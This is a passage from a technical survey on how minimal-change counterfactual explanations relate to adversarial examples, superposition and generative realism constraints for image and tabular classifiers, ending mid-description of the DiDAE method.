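The pixels of an image all use the same units, so images might seem to escape the problem of exchange rates. One popular kind of explanation measures a change simply by its area. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes a classifier stop recognising an object. Their program learns a mask m that gives each part of the image a value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). Rearranged so that λ weights the prediction term, the basic objective is

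λ·p(m) + Σ(1 − m)

where p(m) is the probability of the original class after the removal and the sum is the removed area. Without the area term, the program could simply remove everything. The objective rewards a lower probability, not a change of class, so validity still needs a separate check.

The program can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a blurred version of the image, and mostly used the blur. They also found that the basic objective leads the search to odd patterns that disrupt the network's output. In an image of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In a different image, it created sharp shapes in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised.

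They responded by adding a penalty for roughness:

λ·p(m) + Σ(1 − m) + μ·Σ|∇m|³

Here ∇m is the difference in value between neighbouring parts of the mask. Removing four adjacent cells in the middle of a row incurs the same area penalty as removing four separate ones, but creates two abrupt edges instead of eight. Because the differences are cubed, a gradual edge adds less to the sum than an abrupt one. For example, two steps of 0.5 add 0.25, while a single step of 1 adds 1. By default, λ is 10,000 and μ is 100. The program also learns the mask at a low resolution, enlarges it, and shifts the image randomly by a few pixels during the search so that the result can't depend on exact alignment.

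Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that the odd patterns explain part of the network's behaviour. They exclude these patterns because they want to describe how the network behaves on ordinary images, which is a legitimate question but a different one from which smallest region matters. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 review of such methods, calls these additions key to producing visually compelling explanations, but visual appeal does not show that the masks are faithful.

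Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much the masks depend on the settings, using 1,735 photographs from ImageNet. They varied the blur radius, the number of search steps and the random seed that sets the starting mask. The blur radius helps define the explanation being sought, because it determines what counts as removal, while the other two settings affect only the search for it. All three changed the masks. As the radius grew, masks for a standard network became noisier and more scattered, whereas masks for a version trained to resist adversarial examples became smoother and more concentrated.

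Changing the number of steps had the largest effect on a common accuracy score, which measures how quickly the network recognises the object as the most important pixels return to a blank image. The score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the seed, and 16.6 times as much with the blur radius as with the seed. Some of the variation with steps is unsurprising, because the number of steps ranged from 10 to 450 and a search that stops after 10 has often barely begun. The seed's small effect is also misleading, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the score over all 1,735 photographs before comparing settings. If a new seed shifts each photograph's score independently, this averaging shrinks the variation about 42-fold, so the seed could matter far more for a single image than the ratio of 74 implies.

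The original program always starts with a circle in the centre of the image, which hides the effect of the seed. Bansal and colleagues point out that this biases the result towards one kind of explanation, and that it suits ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle. They also found that masks for adversarially trained networks were more consistent than those for standard networks, by a factor of 1.4 across numbers of steps and 1.22 across seeds. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing standard network, because the adversarially trained networks are different models. They are also less accurate, with GoogLeNet's accuracy falling from 68.9% to 50.9% after adversarial training.

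*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) later removed one of the arbitrary settings, the weight between mask area and probability. Its method fixes the area in advance, finds the best mask of that area, and repeats this for different areas until it has the smallest one that reaches a chosen score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also highlights the advantage of not needing the weight. With this method, "the smallest region" has a definite meaning, but only after someone has chosen what replaces the removed pixels, how smooth the mask must be and what score is enough.

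## Whether imperceptible changes show what the model relies on

The smallest change to a photograph that flips a classifier's decision is usually too faint to see. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) points out that in a picture of a bird, such edits scatter tiny changes well beyond the bird. Either this noise is an artefact that reveals nothing about how the model recognises birds, so the explanation is unfaithful, or the model depends on patterns that people can't see, so the explanation is faithful but hard to use.

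The same noise appears even where gradient search works perfectly, so a poor search is not the main cause. Suppose a linear classifier scores small colour images, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives every value a weight of 0.25 or −0.25. One image scores −6. Raising the values with positive weights by 2/255 and lowering the others by the same amount adds 3,072 × 0.25 × 2/255 = 6.02 to the score. This flips the decision, though nobody could see the difference. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.1, because most of its effects cancel.

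A better search finds even fainter changes. When Carlini and colleagues used a verifier on handwritten digits, the proven smallest changes were smaller than those the attack had found. The noise is therefore not a search artefact. It remains open whether the patterns in it come from the data or from quirks of one network's weights.

### One calculation with two names

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how close the two are for a linear score with weights w that falls m points short of the target. If distance is measured as squared straight-line length, the change δ that minimises the objective of Wachter and colleagues is a multiple of w for every λ, as derived earlier.

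The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises c·max(0, m − w·δ) + ‖δ‖². Before the score reaches the target, the gradient of this expression is −c·w + 2δ, which is zero when δ = (c/2)·w. This change is also a multiple of w. It raises the score by (c/2)‖w‖², so it reaches the target when c = 2m/‖w‖². For any larger c, the minimum stays at the nearest boundary point:

δ = m·w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool, another attack, takes exactly this step. For the toy lender, both attacks therefore give the smallest L2 change. The explanation that minimises the objective of Wachter and colleagues approaches this change as λ grows. Pawelczyk and colleagues claim that the methods coincide at a finite weight, but by their own formula the explanation reaches the target only in the limit. The derivation is the same whether the features are incomes or pixels.

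The resemblance also holds for neural networks trained on tabular data. On COMPAS and Adult, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how different methods ranked the features by their changes. Wachter's method and the two attacks had average rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. When one method had to produce realistic inputs and the other did not, the correlations were only 0.63 to 0.74. All the comparisons used L2 distance, though. The MAD-weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend would have concentrated the changes in fewer features, and the rankings might have matched less well.

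### Meaning and misclassification

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) discuss why counterfactual explanations give useful advice about a loan while adversarial attacks produce noise, if the calculations are the same. They reject two answers from Wachter and colleagues. The first is that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread a change over many features. But changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and although people can see that pixel, it doesn't help them understand the decision. The second is that adversarial images could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift reply that some still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

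They conclude that what matters is whether the features mean anything to the person receiving the explanation. An applicant can understand that £15,000 more income would have changed the decision, but nobody can understand why an image was classified as "building" from the redness of one pixel.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that attacks also work on meaningful features. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do. Freiesleben's main criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a minimal-change explanation need not be. A classifier that was always right would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have a decision boundary, and one could still explain why it read a digit as a 3 by showing the most similar 9.

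This criterion also suggests why the problem is worse for images. Training images of different classes are far apart and cover a tiny part of the space of possible images. A search for a nearby input of another class is therefore likely to end in a region where the classifier had no training data and is unreliable. Models that use a few well-understood features tend to extrapolate better.

Misclassification is a clear criterion for photographs, because people can usually agree on what a photograph shows, but it is harder to apply to loans. Browne and Swift note that when an institution uses a prediction as its decision, there may be no independent truth to check it against.

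Neither criterion settles whether the explanation is faithful, because faithfulness depends only on the model. Misclassification also depends on what the image really shows, and meaning depends on the viewer. If a network classifies a faintly altered image of a dog as a cat, an explanation that identifies the alteration as the cause is faithful even though the classification is wrong.

### Training a network on the noise

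The best evidence that networks use invisible patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it stays useful under every small change an attacker may make. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average is still positive after the attacker has chosen, for each input, the allowed change δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible.

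A feature can help a classifier even if a small change to the input can reverse it. Suppose each of 10,000 measurements of an image averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one measurement identifies the animal only 52% of the time. But if the measurements vary independently, their sum averages 500 for cats and −500 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who lowers every measurement by 0.1 moves the average sum for cats to −500. The attack succeeds because it reverses the evidence that made the classifier accurate.

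To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues:

1. trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images;
2. altered each training image slightly so that this network assigned it a chosen wrong class;
3. relabelled the image with that wrong class;
4. trained a new network from scratch on only the altered, relabelled images;
5. tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

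To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues made one version by choosing each wrong label at random and another by giving every image of a class the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
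|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong, by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower than the other result but more convincing, because everything visible in those training images is matched with the wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify ordinary dogs as cats. The network could do well on the test only by learning from the faint alterations, so these must contain patterns that also help to identify ordinary images.

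The random-label result could have another explanation, because an attack towards "cat" might make an image look very slightly more like a cat, in ways people could recognise if the change were larger. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the randomly labelled set, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. Visible features therefore explain some of the random-label result but apparently none of the fixed-rule result.

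In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was accurate and fairly robust. When they used a standard network to make the adjustments instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the vulnerability depends on which patterns the training data contain as well as on how the network learns.

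Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods designed to produce cleaner explanations may hide features the model uses. This seems to apply to Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty, which suppresses patterns for looking odd even though they affect the network's output.

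### Noise that carries no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can produce noise without these useful patterns. An ordinary attack changes an image x, whose correct class is y, to reduce the target network's loss L(f, x, t), which measures how far the network is from assigning the wrong class t. Nakkiran added the average loss of ten other networks on the correct class:

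L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The attack now looks for changes that fool one network while the other ten still classify the image correctly. A change based on a pattern that all the networks learned from the data would fool the other ten too, so the new term discourages it. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, shifting every label to the next class and allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255.

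| Result | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks almost always succeed within the same limit. But a network trained on Nakkiran's images learns almost nothing from the noise. It learns to match the visible content to the wrong labels, which is why it agrees so often with the shifted labels. Nakkiran concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one finds them.

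The extra loss term gives the two attacks different objectives, so neither result is a search error. Both attacks are designed to fool the network as strongly as possible within a fixed limit, not to find the nearest boundary point. The experiments therefore show that both kinds of noise exist close to the same images, but they do not show which kind the smallest change contains.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern for a network to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is 1. But after a network learned 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so its fragility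 evidently came from memorising the wrong labels. An explanation consisting of that 0.01 change would correctly describe the final network without revealing anything about black and white images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes between the two kinds of noise. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without directly using features of the data.

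### Explanations with no training data behind them

Tabular models also have quirks. Laugel and colleagues call a changed input justified if a path that stays within its class's region connects it to a correctly classified training example. They measured how often unjustified inputs occur. For each person or object, they sampled points out to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, then checked whether chains of small steps could link the sampled points of that class to training examples.

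Across five combinations of dataset and classifier, 29% to 81% of the inputs had unjustified points nearby. The highest figure, 81%, was for a random forest predicting reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby points of the other class were unjustified. On one set of housing data, 63% of inputs had unjustified points nearby with a random forest but 29% did with a support vector machine, so the problem depends on the classifier as well as the data. Logistic regression has no unjustified points, because each side of its flat boundary is a single connected region.

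Laugel and colleagues then tested three explanation programs on inputs where more than a quarter of those points were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the explanations were justified, depending on the program and dataset, and on the reoffending data at least 94% were. The rest ended in pockets with no training data behind them. These rates apply only to the riskiest inputs.

For images, this test probably can't separate useful patterns from quirks. The experiments covered only data with few features, but Laugel and colleagues report early results suggesting that adversarial examples pass the test. If a network classifies a faintly altered image of a dog as a cat, a long path through other images it classifies as cats may connect that image to images of real cats, even though the alteration looks nothing like a cat.

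### Features that share directions

Work from 2025 describes a mechanism that could explain why invisible noise contains traces of useful features. Networks can represent more features than they have internal dimensions by letting features share directions, which researchers call superposition. This sharing causes interference, in which activating one feature slightly changes the network's reading of others.

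Suppose a network must pick which of four classes, A, B, C or D, has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It stores A's evidence minus C's, and B's evidence minus D's. The first number is the score for A, and its negative is the score for C. The second number gives the scores for B and D in the same way. This works well if opposing classes (A and C, or B and D) rarely both have much evidence.

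| | A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| After changes of 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 | B |

The network now outputs B although A still has the most evidence. Half of the change was to C and D, which don't affect whether A or B has more evidence. With four internal numbers, the network could keep the classes separate and would switch to B only when B had the most evidence.

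In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They derived the most effective attack from how each network arranged its features, then compared it with the changes that gradient search found. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

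They also found an explanation for why some attacks fool several networks. When features in the training data occurred independently, different networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues tested how well interference predicted each attack's effect on the classes not directly involved. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". When they compressed a CIFAR-10 classifier's final representation into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the classifier's accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy was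 89% and the correlation was 0.16. Networks without forced compression also showed high correlations, but only when training strongly penalised large weights. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a larger image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a limited number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially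 trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

They also suggest a new explanation for the relabelling experiment, which is that the noise teaches a network to recognise ordinary images because it consists of interfering combinations of useful features. If so, the noise would be partly a feature and partly a bug, because the network uses the same patterns in other images, but natural images never combine them in this way.

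### The same search on another network

If the model causes the noise, changing the model while keeping the search fixed should change what the search finds. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran the same search on a standard network and two adversarially trained versions of the same design. The search made the standard network highly confident in the new class without adding anything recognisable to the image. It achieved high confidence in the adversarially trained networks only by adding visible features of the new class, such as those that distinguish a cheetah from a cougar.

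These changes are not strictly minimal, since the search maximises confidence within a fixed limit on size. But the verifier results of Carlini and colleagues support the same conclusion. Among the runs that finished, the proven nearest boundary point under L∞ was about five times as far away for the adversarially trained network as for the standard one, while the attack's average error was the same for both. Search quality can't explain that difference, because the boundary itself had moved.

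The choice of distance still affects which changes are found for adversarially trained networks. Boreiko and colleagues found that L1 produced isolated pixels with unnatural colours, while L2 altered the background as well as the object. They preferred L1.5 as a compromise. In a study, 18 machine learning researchers judged that 63% of the L1.5 changes introduced meaningful features of the new class, compared with 64% for L2 and 38% for L1. So even with a robust network and a carefully chosen distance, specialists often did not find the changes meaningful.

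Visible changes can be useful to developers. Boreiko and colleagues used them to discover that their classifier associated watermarks with Granny Smith apples because of a bias in the training images, and that other ImageNet classifiers had learned the same shortcut. A search on a standard network might never have revealed the watermark, because fainter changes would have flipped the decision.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes robustness as necessary for explaining image classifiers by changing pixels directly, and *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes plain attacks as impractical for explaining non-robust models. This seems right if the explanation has to be recognisable, but an explanation that only has to be faithful does not require robustness. A developer who has to keep a non-robust network can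 instead restrict the search to realistic images, but the restriction then partly determines what the explanation contains.

### Two meanings of "relies on"

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to Nakkiran and other critics that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also distinguish sensitivity from reliance. A model is sensitive to a pattern if changing the pattern can change its decision, and it relies on the pattern, in their sense, if the pattern helps it classify ordinary inputs.

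Suppose the toy lender's form has a reference code that is 0 for every applicant, and the code happens to have a weight of 30 after training. Changing the code by 0.2 would add 6 points and get the applicant approved. If the distance counts one unit of the code the same as one unit of income, this is the smallest change under L1. The explanation correctly shows that the model is sensitive to the code, but the code has never helped the lender tell applicants apart because it is the same for everyone.

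The formula for the MAD-weighted distance would fail in this case because the code's MAD is 0, and that failure would reveal the problem. In the equivalent problem with images, each pixel varies a great deal, but some combinations of pixel changes almost never occur. The distance would miss this because scaling the pixels one at a time can't make those combinations count as large changes.

If "relies on" means "is sensitive to", every proven smallest change under L1 or L2 shows something the model relies on, however faint the change is. Nakkiran's noise and the reference code both qualify. If it means "uses to classify ordinary inputs", the noise of Ilyas and colleagues qualifies, but Nakkiran's does not. But the relabelling experiment shows only that the alterations to thousands of images together contain useful patterns. The noise in a single explanation could still be mostly a quirk. Stevinson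 and colleagues observe that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and a search for the nearest boundary point does not favour useful patterns over quirks either.

A developer can get some indication of whether a change depends on the data or on one network's weights by training a few new copies of the network and checking whether the change causes errors in them too. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary attacks transferred about half the time, while those designed to avoid shared features almost never did. A change that also causes errors in the copies probably uses something in the data, so better data might fix the error. A change that works only on the original network more likely depends on a quirk of its weights.

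## Whether realism constraints describe the model or the data

Developers usually avoid noisy changes by restricting the search to realistic inputs. They put a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples, between the search and the classifier. The resulting changes are much easier to recognise. But the generator learned from data, not from the classifier, so an explanation found this way could describe either the data or the classifier.

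### Searching through a generator

REVISE, a method from 2019, uses a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an input. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the original input to get a code z.
2. Decode z and run the classifier on the result.
3. Follow the gradient of the objective back through the classifier and the decoder to find how each number in z affects it.
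4. Move z a small step and return to step 2.
5. When the search stops, return the decoded input.

The objective is that of Wachter and colleagues, with the decoded input g(z) in place of x'. The decoder mostly produces outputs that resemble its training data, so the search can rarely reach the faint noise that changes an ordinary image classifier's prediction.

REVISE is a gradient search, and its results still depend on its settings. When Altmeyer and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits, many results looked poor even though the autoencoder could reproduce digits well. They had seen better results with larger steps. A decoder also seldom reproduces the encoder's input exactly, so part of the reported change can exist before the search begins.

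Newer methods for images use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, the program mixes an image x with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε

and the network learns to predict ε. At ᾱ = 0.5, the mixture keeps 71% of each pixel's value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. A typical search adds noise to the original image up to some chosen level, then removes it in small steps, and at each step uses the classifier's gradient to push the image towards the target class. The noise level limits how much can change. With little noise the original mostly survives, while with a lot of noise the diffusion model has to invent much of the picture. These searches are slow. In a benchmark in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, several of them needed 30 to 50 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor.

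### What the generator can add or hide

Suppose a second lender scores applicants on income alone, at 3 points per unit, and that income and savings always rise together among its customers. A generator trained on these customers might control both with one number in its latent code. For an applicant who is 6 points short, the explanation would then be that they need 2 more units of income and 2 more of savings, although the model ignores savings. This explanation is valid and realistic, but the increase in savings comes from the pattern among the lender's customers.

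The generator can also hide a flaw in the model. In the last section, one version of the toy lender gave a weight of 30 to a reference code on the form that was 0 for every applicant. A generator trained only on 0s for that code will output 0, so a search through it cannot find that changing the code by 0.2 would get the applicant approved. This suits an applicant who wants advice, but an auditor would want to know about the code.

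The unnecessary savings change is the easier of these two errors to catch. Restoring the applicant's original savings and rerunning the model would expose it. No test of the returned explanation would reveal the reference code, since the code never appears in it. Altmeyer and colleagues worry mainly about this kind of omission, because realistic explanations might persuade people to trust a model that is highly vulnerable to unrealistic inputs.

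In practice, a generator doesn't always keep the noise out. The same benchmark included a classifier of blond hair in photographs of faces, and tested whether changes that flipped its prediction also flipped that of a separately trained copy. For three diffusion methods, only 20% of the changes from DiME, 29% from FastDiME and 33% from ACE did. Many of the changes from DiME and ACE were faint and low in contrast. These searches probably still exploited quirks of one network's weights, so using a diffusion model does not guarantee that an explanation concerns hair.

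### Faithfulness as a draw from the model

The digit example from the second section shows why Altmeyer and colleagues wanted a different approach. Besides Wachter's method, they had used two others to turn the nine into a seven. Schut's method, which relies on the classifier's confidence to find realistic inputs, produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE produced by far the most convincing seven, but that might be due more to the autoencoder than to the classifier.

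They propose that a changed input x' is faithful if it is a draw from

p_θ(x | y)

which is the distribution of inputs that the model itself associates with the target class y, where θ stands for the model's weights. This is the claim that the second section called typicality. A classifier ordinarily gives the probability of a class for an input, not the reverse, but one can reinterpret its outputs. The logit of a class is its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy E(x | y) as the negative of the logit for y, and treat inputs with low energy as likely: p_θ(x | y) is proportional to exp(−E(x | y)).

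To draw from this distribution they use Langevin sampling. It starts at a random input and repeats the step

x_{j+1} = x_j − (ε²/2)·∇E(x_j | y) + ε·r_j

where ∇E is the gradient of the energy, ε sets the step size and r_j is fresh random noise. Each step moves towards lower energy and then jumps a little at random. The noise stops the samples from all collecting at the lowest point. An explanation's unfaithfulness is its average distance from a set of these samples. Its implausibility is the same average taken over real training examples of the target class.

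Their own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual objective. With λ on the prediction term as before, it minimises

λ·L(x') + d(x, x') + μ·E(x' | y) + ν·Ω(x')

where L is the prediction loss. The energy term pulls the explanation towards inputs that the model finds typical of y. The last term comes from conformal prediction, which uses examples with known labels to calibrate a set of possible labels for each input, so that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Ω penalises inputs for which the set contains more than one label. On the California Housing data, the published settings amount to λ = 10, μ = 1 and ν = 5.

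Altmeyer and colleagues compared the methods on two kinds of model. One was an ensemble of ordinary networks, whose outputs they averaged. The other was an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones at the same time. These are the results on California Housing, where lower is better:

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
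|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The implausibility columns are more interesting because they don't rely on the new definition. REVISE's explanations were equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, although only the joint energy models had learned what realistic houses look like, as one would expect if the realism came from the autoencoder. ECCCo's explanations were unrealistic for the ordinary networks and nearly as realistic as REVISE's for the joint energy models. A developer could therefore use ECCCo's explanations, but not REVISE's, to tell whether a model has learned what realistic houses look like.

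The unfaithfulness results are less impressive. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's score was only 9% lower than Wachter's. On MNIST, using a measure of structural difference between images, the scores for an ordinary network were 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter's method and 0.248 for REVISE. For a convolutional network, they were 0.248, 0.249 and 0.248.

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives realistic explanations if and only if the model has learned realistic ones. The housing data support this, but their full MNIST results do not. On MNIST, ECCCo's implausibility was 0.46 for a joint energy model, 0.42 for an ordinary network and 0.39 for a convolutional one, the reverse of the order their conclusion predicts. A version of ECCCo that searches through a compressed representation scored 0.31 for all three models, so it did not distinguish between them.

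### What the definition leaves open

A classifier's decisions do not determine p_θ(x | y). The probability that a network gives each class depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes which inputs have low energy.

Suppose the toy lender's logit of approval is its score and its logit of refusal is 0. Adding −½‖x − c‖² to both, for any point c, leaves every applicant's decision and its probability unchanged, but the distribution for approval becomes a normal distribution centred at c + (3, 2, 1). The choice of c therefore determines the "typical approved applicant". If we choose a c with 3 fewer units of income, 2 fewer units of savings and 1 less year in the job than the refused applicant, the centre is the refused applicant.

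Two models that assign the same class probabilities to every input can thus have entirely different "faithful" explanations. Although the added function is part of the network's weights, ordinary training depends only on the differences between logits, so there is little reason to think that the part they share means anything. In a joint energy model, training also constrains the shared part, so it is reasonable to count it as part of what the model has learned.

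The samples also depend on the sampling procedure. Langevin sampling is a gradient search with added noise, and it reproduces p_θ(x | y) exactly only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Altmeyer and colleagues ran it for 500 steps and, following common practice, set the step size and the noise separately. They multiplied the gradient by 1, which under the Langevin formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. They used 0.01, so their sampler mostly performs plain gradient descent.

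For the original toy lender, each step adds 3 units of income, 2 of savings and 1 year in the job. After 500 steps the "typical" approved applicant has 1,500 more units of income than the starting point, and after 1,000 steps 3,000 more. There is no right number of steps, because exp(score) grows without limit and so can't be turned into a probability distribution. ReLU networks are also linear far from the data, and their logits can grow without limit in the same way. ECCCo's search can also go on forever. With μ = 1, each extra unit of income adds 1 to the distance but lowers the energy by 3, so the objective never stops falling. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots. A penalty on the squared energy would prevent this, but they used it on only one of their eight datasets.

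ECCCo's good unfaithfulness score is also unsurprising, since the method minimises the same energy that the sampler descends. The score still differs from the objective, because it measures distance to samples that start elsewhere. But one comparison in the appendix suggests that the score depends on more than the explanations. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried a variant, ECCCo-L1, that penalises distance to the samples directly. With the faithfulness term switched off, ECCCo and ECCCo-L1 have the same objective, and for the ordinary ensemble on California Housing they returned changes of the same average size (1.08) and implausibility (1.16). Yet their unfaithfulness scores were 4.05 and 1.24, a gap eight times as large as ECCCo's advantage over Wachter's method.

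The most important finding for minimal-change explanations is that closeness to the original input tends to correlate negatively with faithfulness as Altmeyer and colleagues define it. For the same ensemble, the average L1 size of the change was 1.05 with Wachter's method, 4.77 with ECCCo and 5.42 with REVISE. A quarter of the REVISE results did not flip the decision. A solver that found the provably smallest change would probably score worse on their measure than Wachter's method, since it would stop even nearer the original.

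Typicality and nearness are different claims, so this isn't a contradiction. The definition seems useful for judging whether a model has learned what its classes look like, at least if training gives the energies a meaning. But when the question is what would have flipped this decision, it would be a mistake to reject a small change as unfaithful because it scores badly.

### Changing the model or the solver

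If realistic explanations are faithful only when the model has learned what realistic inputs look like, developers could train the model to learn this. *Counterfactual Training*, a later paper from the same group, does so. In each round, a gradient search generates changed inputs for some of the training examples. Training then lowers the energy of real examples of the target class and raises the energy of the changed inputs. These two effects begin to cancel as the changed inputs become more realistic. The method also takes inputs from partway through the search, while the changes are still small, and uses them as adversarial examples that the model must classify correctly.

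The new paper drops the conformal term from ECCCo because faithfulness depended mainly on the energy term. This fits the earlier results, where removing the conformal term raised unfaithfulness on California Housing only from 3.69 to 3.70.

The training reduced the implausibility of ECCCo's explanations by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and by 6% on MNIST, with no significant effect on the fourth, Adult. In another test, which prohibited changes to certain features, such as age, the changes needed after the training were 18% smaller on average across nine datasets, but 18% larger on one credit dataset and 35% larger on MNIST. The paper attributes the MNIST increase to the new training removing the ordinary network's vulnerability to very small adversarial changes. Like adversarial training, this approach produces a different model, so a bank cannot use it to explain a refusal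 it has already made.

*CONFEX* keeps the model and replaces the gradient search with an exact solver. It makes three criticisms of ECCCo. The conformal guarantee holds for inputs drawn the same way as the calibration examples, but counterfactuals come from a targeted search. ECCCo only discourages label sets with more than one label, so it may still return an ambiguous input. It also needs energy-based training to produce realistic results.

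*CONFEX* instead looks for the smallest change to an input whose label set contains only the target class. One version recalibrates the set for each candidate, using only labelled examples within a fixed distance of it. If there are too few, the set includes every label and the solver rejects the candidate. At the 2% error rate in the paper's illustration, the formula requires at least 49 such examples.

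This removes search error and gives the constraint a precise meaning. But the constraint also prevents the solver from returning any point in a region without data, even if the model changes its decision easily there. The toy lender's reference code would stay hidden, even though the solver's result comes with a proof. Realism constraints can therefore hide flaws even when the method uses no generator or gradient.

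### Edits along dictionary directions

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) removes the gradient from image explanations too. Its method, DiDAE, takes a large pretrained image network and leaves it unchanged. The network turns an image into a vector z, and a dictionary supplies directions in the space of these vectors, each meant to correspond to one visual feature. DiDAE then:

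1. measures how much of each direction is present in z;
2. picks a direction v and increases or decreases its amount, whichever moves the classifier's score towards the other class;
3. sets that amount to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images;
4. uses a diffusion decoder to turn the new vector into an image, with stored noise that preserves details such as pose and layout;
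5. runs the real classifier on the image.

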